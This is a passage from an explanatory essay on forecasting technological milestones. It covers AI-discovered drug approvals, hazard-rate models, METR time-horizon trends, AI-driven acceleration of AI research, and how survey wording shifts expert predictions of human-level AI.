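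People disagree about whether zasocitinib counts as AI-discovered. Nimbus assessed more than 13,000 compounds using physics-based simulation combined with machine learning, but researchers already knew that the protein the drug acts on was a promising target. World Pharma Today covered the drug under the headline *ai crafted pill succeeds trials of plaque psoriasis patients*, but Peter Tummino, the head of research at Nimbus, has said that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". AI can help choose the target, design the molecule or predict how it will behave, and there is no agreed rule about how much of this makes a drug "AI-discovered".

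Two other drugs in Phase III have different claims to the title. Insilico Medicine's rentosertib treats a disease that scars the lungs, and both its target and its molecule came from generative AI. The first patient in its Phase III trial received a dose in September 2026. The trial will enrol about 320 people in China and should produce its main results around October 2029. Generate Biomedicines' GB-0895 is an antibody for severe asthma that the company "optimized using AI". Its main results are due between late 2028 and early 2029.

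About 92% of drugs under FDA review are eventually approved, and a forecast for zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug now under review, can start from that base rate. In two large trials, 69–71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% on a placebo. It also beat Sotyktu, a drug already on the market that blocks the same protein, on every main measure in a direct comparison. These results support raising the chance of approval by the end of 2028 to 95%. The chance of approval by mid-2027 should be somewhat lower, perhaps 88%, because the 92% includes drugs that the FDA approved late, after asking for more information.

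If zasocitinib does not count, GB-0895 is probably next. The base rate of success from Phase III is 50%. If the application and review take a year or more after the trial results, most of that probability falls in 2030 and 2031. The 50% may be too high, because respiratory drugs have the lowest success rate from Phase I of any group in Chancellor's figures, at 4.5%.

Regulators in China will probably decide on rentosertib first. One of its lead investigators expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase III if all goes well, which means 2029 or 2030. The FDA may want evidence from patients outside China, and the drug's earlier trial had only 71 patients and lasted 12 weeks. A 25% chance of FDA approval by 2035 seems reasonable.

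The remaining candidates are at earlier stages. If ten of them are now in Phase II and each has a 15% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or 80%. The table lists 70% by 2035 because some would finish later. It also includes a small chance of an unusually fast approval before 2029.

The chance that at least one of the drugs has won approval by a given year is 1 minus the product of each drug's chance of not having won it. For 2032 without zasocitinib, this gives 1 − 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.65, or 71%. The last column uses a 50% chance that people will accept zasocitinib as AI-discovered.

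| By | GB-0895 | Rentosertib | Others | First approval if zasocitinib does not count | First approval if it counts | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 44% |
| End of 2028 | 0% | 0% | 5% | 5% | 95% | 50% |
| End of 2030 | 35% | 0% | 10% | 42% | 97% | 69% |
| End of 2032 | 50% | 10% | 35% | 71% | 99% | 85% |
| End of 2035 | 50% | 25% | 70% | 89% | 99% | 94% |

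Changing the definition moves the median from March 2027 to 2031, more than any plausible change in the success rates would. In the last column the median falls at the end of 2028, when an approval is unlikely under either definition. A forecaster should therefore choose one definition before March and publish the curve for it. The choice of regulator also matters, because if Chinese approval were enough, rentosertib could reach the milestone before GB-0895.

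The forecast relies on pass rates for ordinary drugs, and AI-discovered drugs may have different ones. BCG's *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* introduces a first analysis of the drugs that AI-focused biotech companies had in trials. The full paper (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80–90% of the drugs passed Phase I and about 40% passed Phase II, though the Phase II figure is based on very few drugs. If 85% passed Phase I and later pass rates matched BIO's, the likelihood of approval from Phase I would be 13% instead of 7.9%. Raising the Phase II pass rate to 40% would increase it to 18%.

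The Phase I results are weak evidence, though, because pass rates depend on how strict companies are about which drugs they advance, and a small company with one or two drugs has a strong incentive to continue. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, also reports better Phase I results but warns that the advantage may not last. An AI-identified drug from Verge Genomics for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, has already failed to get past an early trial.

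Even a large improvement in discovery would not bring the date forward much. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, Wendy Netter Epstein and Sarfaraz Niazi argue that once AI can find promising molecules quickly, testing and approval will limit the speed of development. Schuhmacher and colleagues put the average time from first idea to launch at 14 years, of which trials and review take 8 to 10. Cutting the other 4 to 6 years by 90% would still leave a total of about 9 to 10 years. The first approval will come from a drug already in trials, so faster discovery now can affect only later approvals.

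### Thirty attempts and a shared obstacle

Published comparisons between AI and drug success rates, such as the one by Jayatunga and colleagues, concern AI-discovered drugs. Davidson's published reference classes for AGI do not include drug candidates. The calculations below, which apply drug success rates to AI capabilities, are only illustrations, as is the forecast in the table above, which starts from published pass rates.

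Suppose that researchers are pursuing 30 different approaches to some AI capability, and that each has the same 7.9% chance of working as a drug entering Phase I. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.079)³⁰ = 92%

On average, between two and three approaches succeed and more than 27 fail. Someone who studied them one at a time could correctly judge that each would probably fail, yet wrongly conclude that the capability would not arrive.

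As with the routes to human-level AI, the weak point is independence. Suppose there is a 30% chance of an obstacle that defeats all 30, such as a need for training data that does not exist. To keep each approach's overall chance at 7.9%, its chance when there is no obstacle has to be 0.079/0.7, or 11.3%. The chance that at least one works is then

0.7 × [1 − (1 − 0.113)³⁰] = 68%

A forecaster who looked at any single approach would see no difference between the two cases. But the probability that the milestone never arrives has risen from 8% to 32%, and adding more approaches could not bring it below 30%.

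Early failures are also stronger evidence against later success when the approaches may share an obstacle. If the approaches are independent and the first 20 fail, the chance that at least one of the remaining ten works is still 56%. If there may be a shared obstacle, the 20 failures raise its probability from 30% to 82%, and the chance that at least one of the last ten works is only 12%. Optimists and pessimists who draw opposite lessons from a series of failures may therefore agree about how hard each attempt is but disagree about how much the attempts have in common.

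Drug development gives some reason to take shared obstacles seriously. In the 2004 duration study, the Phase III pass rate was 94% for HIV drugs but 33% for Alzheimer's drugs. Drugs for one disease often rest on the same theory of its cause, so they can all fail if that theory is wrong. The pass rates alone cannot prove a shared cause of failure, because the Alzheimer's drugs might have failed for unrelated reasons.

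### The first success sets the date

Successful drugs take about a decade on average, but some take much less time. The lung cancer drug osimertinib went from its first human trial in March 2013 to FDA approval in November 2015. Average times also vary by disease. Adams and Brantner found that HIV drugs took an average of 5.5 years from Phase I to the market, while drugs for Parkinson's disease took almost twice as long.

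Stages that must come one after another work in the other direction, because they make very early success rare. Suppose a successful approach has to pass k stages, and each has the same constant hazard λ of being completed. Shortly after the start, the chance that all of them are complete is approximately

(λt)ᵏ / k!

Doubling a short period doubles the chance of success when there is one stage, but multiplies it by almost 16 when there are four, because the chance starts out so close to zero. An early success requires all four stages to go unusually fast.

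The next figures combine both effects, assuming that all 30 approaches start today and that a successful approach takes 10.5 years on average, either in a single stage or in four equal stages.

| | By year 2 | By year 5 | By year 10 | By year 20 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approach, certain to work, one stage | 17% | 38% | 61% | 85% | 100% |
| One approach, certain to work, four stages | 1% | 13% | 53% | 95% | 100% |
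| First of 30, one stage | 34% | 60% | 78% | 88% | 92% |
| First of 30, four stages | 2% | 26% | 72% | 90% | 92% |
| First of 30, four stages, possible shared obstacle | 2% | 24% | 59% | 68% | 68% |

If the work has four stages and the approaches are independent, the median arrival time is 7.1 years, more than three years shorter than the average time a successful approach takes. A forecaster who relied on how long typical successful projects took would therefore predict too late a date for the milestone.

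The possible obstacle lowers the chance of reaching the milestone by year 5 only from 26% to 24%, but it lowers the chance of ever reaching it by 24 percentage points. As with cured patients, the early years provide almost no evidence about whether the obstacle exists. It barely matters to someone who cares only about the next five years, but it is one of the most important inputs for someone planning for mid-century.

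The assumption that all the approaches start together is convenient but unrealistic. If their start dates are spread over many years, the first success tends to come later, because fewer approaches have had time to finish by any given date. A forecaster should expect the milestone sooner if some approaches are known to have completed several stages already. Similarly, the forecast for AI-discovered drugs depends mostly on zasocitinib, which is already at the last stage.

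### Where the comparison breaks down

AI research has no fixed phases. Published figures show that drugs entering Phase III succeed about half the time, but no comparable figures exist for AI methods that have so far worked only in small experiments. Researchers could define stages for a particular milestone, but they would have few past cases from which to estimate the pass rates, and they might learn only afterwards that another stage was necessary.

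No regulator decides when an AI capability has arrived. For drugs, FDA review guarantees a minimum delay and gives a date on which to expect news. By contrast, an AI company may find a new ability in a model on the day training ends, or users may find it months after release. Most AI capabilities also have no equivalent of the clinical trials that set the pace for drugs, because testing software does not require watching patients for a year. Forecasters therefore cannot use the 10.5-year average for drugs to estimate how long an AI approach will take. The comparison fits better if the milestone is the widespread use of AI in a regulated field such as medicine, where approval takes time.

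AI also has no register of failed approaches. Drug companies must publicly register many of their trials, though gaps in those records still distort the estimates above. AI companies have no such duty and often don't disclose unsuccessful training runs. Without a count of failures, nobody can calculate a success rate for AI approaches to replace the 7.9% borrowed from drug development.

Even with a register, it would be hard to say what counts as one approach. A drug is a particular molecule, yet the choice between counting drugs and counting indications can change the measured success rate by half. Two laboratories that train similar language models on similar data might be pursuing one approach or two. If the 30 approaches in the example were variations on three, the chance of at least one success at 7.9% each would be 22% instead of 92%.

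Failure can also reflect a business decision. Adams and Brantner cite a survey in which companies gave economic reasons for over 30% of the drugs they dropped. An AI company may likewise abandon a workable method because another product earns more, and a competitor can take up the method later.

The largest difference may be that an AI team can learn from each failed experiment and change its method, whereas a drug company cannot redesign a molecule halfway through its trials. Suppose the 30 approaches are tried one after another and their chances of success rise evenly from 1% to 14.8%, which keeps the average at 7.9%. The probability that at least one works is still 92%, but the probability of a success among the first ten drops from 56% to 27%. Early failures are then less discouraging, because the early attempts never had much chance of success.

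However, learning does not guarantee better odds. Drug researchers also learn from failures, and they know far more biology than they did twenty years ago, yet the likelihood of approval in Chancellor's series has fallen with every update. If researchers solve the easy problems first, the remaining ones can get harder faster than researchers get better at solving them.

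## Does the hazard rate stay the same, and what changes it?

Bernhard Riemann published his hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers in 1859, so it had been open for 166 years at the end of 2025. The time-invariant rule, which forecasts the remaining wait from the wait so far, gave a 0.6% chance (1 − 166/167) of a proof in 2026. AI Impacts' study of how long notable conjectures stay open gave almost the same rate, about 1 in 170 a year, which implies that half of such conjectures stay open for more than 118 years. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in November 2026 that was found jointly with the company's AI, Claude.

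Both figures describe a period in which people did all the searching. Once AI was used too, the 166 years of failure were still good evidence that the problem was hard, but poor evidence of how long a much faster search would take. Restarting the count from when AI became useful for research mathematics doesn't help much either. If that were one year ago, the rule would give every open conjecture an even chance of being proved in the next year, which is far too high.

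### One proof and a run of proofs

A single proof is weak evidence that the rate has changed. Suppose someone had listed 50 notable conjectures at the start of 2026 and wondered whether AI had raised the yearly chance of a proof from 1 in 170 to 1 in 17. The probability of exactly one proof that year would have been 22% at the old rate and 15% at the new one, so one proof would have been slight evidence against the increase. The probability of exactly three would have been 0.3% at the old rate and 23% at the new one, so three proofs would have been strong evidence for it.

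The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was ten times as likely at the higher rate, so someone who had picked the problem beforehand would have learned more from the proof. But most people who now calculate the problem's base rate picked it because it was proved.

The mathematics of 2026 looks much more like three proofs than one. In October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which uses a proof produced by an internal Anthropic model to refute two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI posted manuscripts the same month with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. That total includes the problems the model failed to solve. At a rate of 1 in 170 a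 year, 4,000 problems would yield about 24 solutions annually.

The comparison is rough because "progress" on a problem may fall short of solving it, and many of the 4,000 problems were probably easier or more neglected than the famous conjectures in AI Impacts' study. Still, if only a fifth of the 372 were full solutions, one release would have contained three years' worth of solutions at the old rate.

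The change also showed in benchmark scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the company's September 2026 model, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems with known answers. A forecaster who followed such scores could have raised their estimate of the hazard rate before the famous proofs appeared.

### Predicting when an ability reaches a target

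Threshold-crossing models make this kind of evidence the basis of the forecast. They assume that a milestone arrives when some measured ability reaches a target. If the ability doubles every d months, then after t months it equals its current level times 2^(t/d). Setting this equal to the target gives

t = d × log₂(target/current)

AI forecasters most often use the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced it for METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR hires skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, which mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI six times on each task and fits a curve relating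 the AI's success rate to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard the tasks are rather than how long the AI works on them, and the AI is usually several times faster than a person.

In early 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes, and the best model's horizon had been doubling every seven months. GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes that August. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks were too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated the measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks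 are estimates.

Suppose a milestone requires a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. Reaching it from 40 hours means a 50-fold increase, or 5.6 doublings. That would take 20 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or 40 months at the older pace of one doubling every seven months.

An error in the doubling time multiplies the whole wait, so it shifts the forecast most when the target is far away, while an error in the target adds a fixed number of doublings. If the milestone needs a horizon ten times longer than assumed, that adds 3.3 doublings, or 12 months at the faster pace.

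When a year passes without the milestone, a constant hazard moves the median date a year later. A threshold forecast's median doesn't move if the horizon has grown on schedule, because the forecaster never expected the milestone that year. The hazard in a threshold forecast starts near zero and climbs as the horizon approaches the range of plausible targets. Until the horizon has passed some of those targets, the forecaster learns mostly from the yearly measurements and little from the milestone's absence.

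### How good are the measurements?

The doubling time seems fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take, including their failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3, though that is only about four months of progress at the current pace. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's stronger professionals had worked on the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time too.

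Some doublings of AI time horizons may be harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress would look unusually fast while the best models were crossing the 2-to-30-minute range, but this cannot explain the recent pace because they passed that range before 2026.

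Noise in the recent 50% estimates may also have inflated the latest figures. In a forum discussion, *METR Time Horizons*, one participant finds it odd that the 50% and 80% horizons have diverged after growing together for years, which such noise could explain.

### From test tasks to real work

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do eight hours of a professional's job. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs depend on colleagues, background knowledge and goals nobody has fully specified. The human times come from people new to each task, who take longer than someone who knows the project would.

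Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated this gap from OpenAI and Google figures on their own employees' use of AI. For real tasks, the 80% horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The METR horizons estimated from the same models' benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times longer. Naam answers the objection that some of the employees' tasks may be impossible. If 15% were, an AI would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If the failure rate per minute of work is constant, that would shorten the measured horizon about fourfold, which still leaves most of a 33-fold gap.

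Other tests also show a gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. For its November update, METR asked models to design evaluations it could use in its own research, and its staff judged none of them good enough. But Claude Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar", while every model from a year earlier had been clearly below it.

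Whether the gap is constant matters most for a forecast. A constant 33-fold gap adds five doublings. The table shows how this changes the wait from a horizon of 40 hours, assuming the ratio is the same at 50% success as at 80%.

| Horizon the milestone needs | Gap between tests and real work | Doublings | Wait if d = 3.6 months | Wait if d = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | None | 2.0 | 7 months | 14 months |
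| One working year | None | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |
| Ten working years | None | 9.0 | 32 months | 63 months |
| One working year | 33-fold | 10.7 | 38 months | 75 months |
| Ten working years | 33-fold | 14.0 | 50 months | 98 months |

The waits range from seven months to eight years, even though every row uses the same measurement and assumes steady exponential growth. Quoting only the 20-month figure means choosing a value for each of the three inputs.

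If the gap is growing, the range is wider still, because real work would then have its own, longer doubling time. Naam reports that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Four months of data from one company cannot settle whether the gap is growing, but nobody has a longer record of real work to compare it with.

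### When AI speeds up AI research

The AI Futures Model, which AI Futures Project published in December 2025, combines a threshold with a feedback loop. It tracks effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. In the first version, the forecaster chose the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need, and the model used METR's trend to calculate how much effective compute that would take. Research speeds up as AI takes over coding and, later, judging which experiments are worth running, a skill the group calls research taste. Effective compute then grows faster, so AI reaches the next threshold sooner.

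A simpler calculation shows what such feedback does to dates. Suppose the pace of progress doubles every year. A target that is R months away at today's pace then arrives after

t = 12 × log₂(1 + R × ln 2/12)

months. A wait of 7 months shrinks only to 6, but 20 months becomes 13 and 75 months becomes 29. The feedback shortens long waits the most, so it makes the range of dates narrower as well as earlier. Much of the disagreement between forecasters comes down to whether they expect this acceleration.

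In the first update of 2026, AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was the faster growth in task length. Another was that Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at Kokotajlo's four-month doubling time.

A judgement about one model had therefore changed the date by about half a year. By August, Lifland and colleagues were saying that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". They did not know which horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon did. People also disagreed strongly about whether the horizon would grow faster than exponentially as effective compute increased, and the answer could change the forecast enormously.

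Their preferred replacement was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolated the uplift minus 1. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast and the milestone needs an uplift of 5, then 0.5 has to grow to 4, which takes three doublings. Uplift measures real work directly, though it often depends on engineers' own estimates of how much AI helps them. They also tried extrapolating AI companies' revenue.

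The largest change came in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's scores on its own benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If AI caused 80% of the increase, as METR guessed, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times, which would put the acceleration from AI alone between about 1.2 and 2.6 times.

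Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to predict when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extrapolate AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolate the speed-up gained per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
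| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Several of the methods start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. If those inputs are too high, the dates based on them will all be too early. In the last method, the model had given a speed-up this large less than a 4% chance, so the surviving runs are a small fraction of the total. A result that unlikely is also a reason to suspect that the model is wrong, in which case the surviving runs may be wrong too. The group looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion. When it also required the runs to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

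Outsiders can check little of the underlying evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### What could lower the hazard

A trend can also slow down. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, expect growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow, which would reduce the pace of progress unless automation made up for it. If hardware accounted for half of the growth in effective compute and the supply of chips stopped growing, the doubling time would lengthen from, for example, 3.6 months to 7.2 months.

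A gradual slowdown can delay a milestone or prevent it from ever arriving. Suppose the pace of progress halves every two years. All future progress would then add up to only about 35 months (24/ln 2) of progress at today's pace. A target that is 20 months away at today's pace would take 30 months, and one that is 38 months away would never be reached. A forecaster who takes such a slowdown seriously should therefore raise the probability that the milestone never arrives, as well as the median arrival time.

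Money limits growth most once a company has shifted its spending to whatever works best. *METR Time Horizons* includes the argument that the time horizon will grow more slowly once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. A company that spends 1% of its compute budget on reinforcement learning can increase that amount 50-fold without raising the total, but once it spends half, it can only double it.

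A lack of training data may limit AI progress in judgement. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can score the attempts, as in METR's original tasks. Nobody has a comparable supply of scored examples for choosing a good research direction, so a milestone that needs this skill could come much later than the horizon trend suggests.

Regulation, by contrast, can reduce the hazard abruptly. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, but their dates don't account for that possibility. Suppose the chance of a milestone before 2028 is 50% with no slowdown, and there is a 20% chance of a pause that would push it past that date. The probability is then 80% of 50%, or 40%. When a pause ends, the hazard could be higher than before if companies have kept buying chips and improving algorithms during it.

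### Failure during a task

Hazard rates are also used to study how AI agents fail during tasks, which is easy to confuse with forecasting when milestones arrive. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies survival analysis to METR's data. The event is an agent's failure, and time is measured by how long a human would need for the task, so the analysis doesn't give calendar dates.

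Ord found that a constant hazard fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve. Under a constant hazard, each agent has a half-life equal to its 50% horizon, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-hour task. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was a quarter. One natural explanation for a constant hazard is that a long task consists of many steps, and failing any of them means failing the whole task.

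In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted a correction from a new analysis that fitted the Weibull distribution. It found a shape parameter k significantly below 1 for every model, which means the hazard rate falls as a task goes on. The AI systems clustered around k = 0.6, while humans had about 0.37. The next figures apply these values to agents with the same 50% horizon.

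| Task length | Constant hazard | k = 0.6, typical AI | k = 0.37, humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A falling hazard makes an agent better at very long tasks but less reliable at short ones. This affects the forecast date of any milestone that requires high reliability. With a constant hazard, the 99% horizon is about 1/70 of the 50% horizon, so it reaches any given length 6.1 doublings later, or 22 months at the current pace. If the hazard falls with k = 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,200 of the 50% horizon, and the delay is 37 months. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon 20 times longer, so this delay is very uncertain.

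It is also unclear whether the hazard really falls during a task. Ord noted in 2025 that some tasks may be harder per minute than others. Pooling them would make the hazard appear to fall even if it were constant within each task, as happened when Proschan pooled failure data from the aircraft air conditioners.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved in November that if we allow for differences between tasks, a fitted k of 0.6 for the pooled curve is compatible with any true k of 0.6 or more within the tasks. We therefore can't tell from the pooled curve alone whether the hazard within tasks is falling, constant or rising.

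Running the same agent on the same task several times helps show whether success varies from run to run or from task to task. Two runs would both succeed 25% of the time if every task of a certain length had a 50% chance of success, but 50% of the time if half the tasks were certain successes and half certain failures. METR's data lie between these extremes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao converts another researcher's comparison of single and repeated runs into a k of about 1.6, which would mean a rising hazard.

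Even that conclusion depends on the first steps of a long task being as easy as the same steps on their own. Zhao tested this by giving the open model Qwen3-8B 100 chains of simple arithmetic and running each eight times at each length. The model got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 when the chain continued to 48 steps. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop on longer chains. Most of Qwen3-8B's drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

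The experiments used small models and an artificial task, so the size of the drop may not carry over to software engineering. But they give a reason to doubt that METR's curves show what happens within a task. To find out, evaluators would have to check agents' work at fixed points during the task, instead of scoring only the final result.

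## How much do the answers depend on how the question is put?

A forecaster can describe a curve of arrival dates by giving a probability for each of several fixed years or a year for each of several fixed probabilities. Someone with consistent beliefs would produce the same curve both ways, but AI researchers, as a group, produce different curves.

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the researchers gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the chance would reach 50% in 17 years according to answers in the first format and in 34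 years according to answers in the second. The survey assigned the formats at random, so the gap comes from the format rather than from differences between the two groups.

AI Impacts ran the survey carefully. It wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, offered $50 for taking part, and received 2,778 responses, from 15% of the working addresses. But the respondents were experts in AI, not forecasting. In the 2025 journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues note that only 7.6% had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Many of the others probably made up a date on the spot, and wording matters most when people do that.

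Adamczewski (2024) published the raw answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* The answers also cover a second milestone, the automation of all occupations, which AI Impacts asked a different random group about.

| Question | Median answer, all tasks | Median answer, all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance? | 5 years | 40 years |
| Years until a 50% chance? | 20 years | 70 years |
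| Years until a 90% chance? | 50 years | 100 years |
| Chance within 10 years? | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years? | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations)? | 50% | 10% |

Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, and they gave the two equal weight. One likely reason for the gap is that doubters can answer one format more easily than the other. Asking for the year of a 90% chance assumes that such a year exists. Someone who thinks the milestone has an 80% chance of ever arriving has to type "never" into a box meant for a number. Hardly anyone did. AI Impacts counted each "never" as 100 million years, and the average answer for when all tasks would reach a 90% chance was 457,000 years, which suggests about four such answers among some 860 people. Doubters asked for a probability could give a low one, and at least 15% of researchers gave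 all tasks a chance of 10% or less within 40 years. Some of them may have expected the milestone to arrive later, and others may have expected it never to arrive.

### All tasks and all occupations

After combining the question formats, Grace and colleagues put the date by which machines have an even chance of being able to do all tasks at 2047, and all occupations at 2116. The second date should be no later than the first, because occupations consist of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The gap exceeded 60 years in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

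The two questions differed in more than the key word. Before giving a date for all occupations, researchers gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made automating all occupations seem harder. Some researchers may also have pictured employers replacing people, although they were told to consider only feasibility.

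Only the question about tasks included the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". That difference is too small to explain the gap. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the survey's curves, the probability of automating all occupations reaches 20% in 2051, by which time the probability for all tasks has passed 50%. The missing assumption could account for this alone only if researchers saw at least a 60% chance of a disruption that prevented automation by 2051.

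Readers mostly see the earlier date. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that gave at least one of the two results. Six gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and one also gave the later date, for occupations.

AI Impacts also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level ability their own area had covered since they joined it. Extending each person's answer at a constant speed gave a median of 19 more years, much closer to the 24 years for all tasks than to the 93 for all occupations.

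### From three answers to one curve

Grace and colleagues produced a single forecast by fitting a gamma distribution to each person's three answers and averaging the curves. The gamma distribution is right-skewed and has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through two of the points but usually not all three. One researcher gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski refitted the answers with curves that pass through every point, and the average barely changed.

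The more serious limitation is that a gamma curve always rises to 100%. Someone who answers 5%, 8% and 10% for the three dates may believe that the milestone will probably never arrive, but a gamma curve fitted to those answers can only represent a very late arrival. The survey therefore cannot report how likely respondents thought it was that the milestone would never arrive.

For the years 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found that researchers' answers about all occupations fell into two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. Averaging them gives a probability in between, which few researchers chose. Because the answers near 0% pull the average down, the averaged curve reaches 50% around 2110 but does not reach 80% until 2843.

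Adamczewski preferred to take the median probability for each year and to pool the two milestones, but had very little confidence that the median was the better choice. This method gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Researchers disagreed widely regardless of the method, and the middle half of their answers for 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%.

### What moved between 2022 and 2023

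| Chance reached | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, 10% | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| All tasks, 50% | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| All occupations, 10% | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| All occupations, 50% | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The even-odds date for all tasks moved by one year in the six years to 2022 and by 13 years in the next fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Framing cannot explain the jump, because AI Impacts used the same wording and the same mix of formats in 2022 and 2023. Even with the format that produces later dates, the 2023 forecast was 34 years, less than the 37 years for both formats combined in 2022. The 2023 survey covered six venues instead of two, but researchers from the original two answered much like the rest.

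Predictions for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, moved earlier by only one year on average. Most of the predicted dates were already less than ten years away, so they could not move as far.

A bias that stays the same from one survey to the next cancels out when the two are compared, so these surveys are a better guide to how opinion is changing than to when milestones will arrive. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still treated 2047 as the latest figure from a large expert survey. That figure predates most of the progress that has since moved other forecasts.

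### What a condition takes out of "never"

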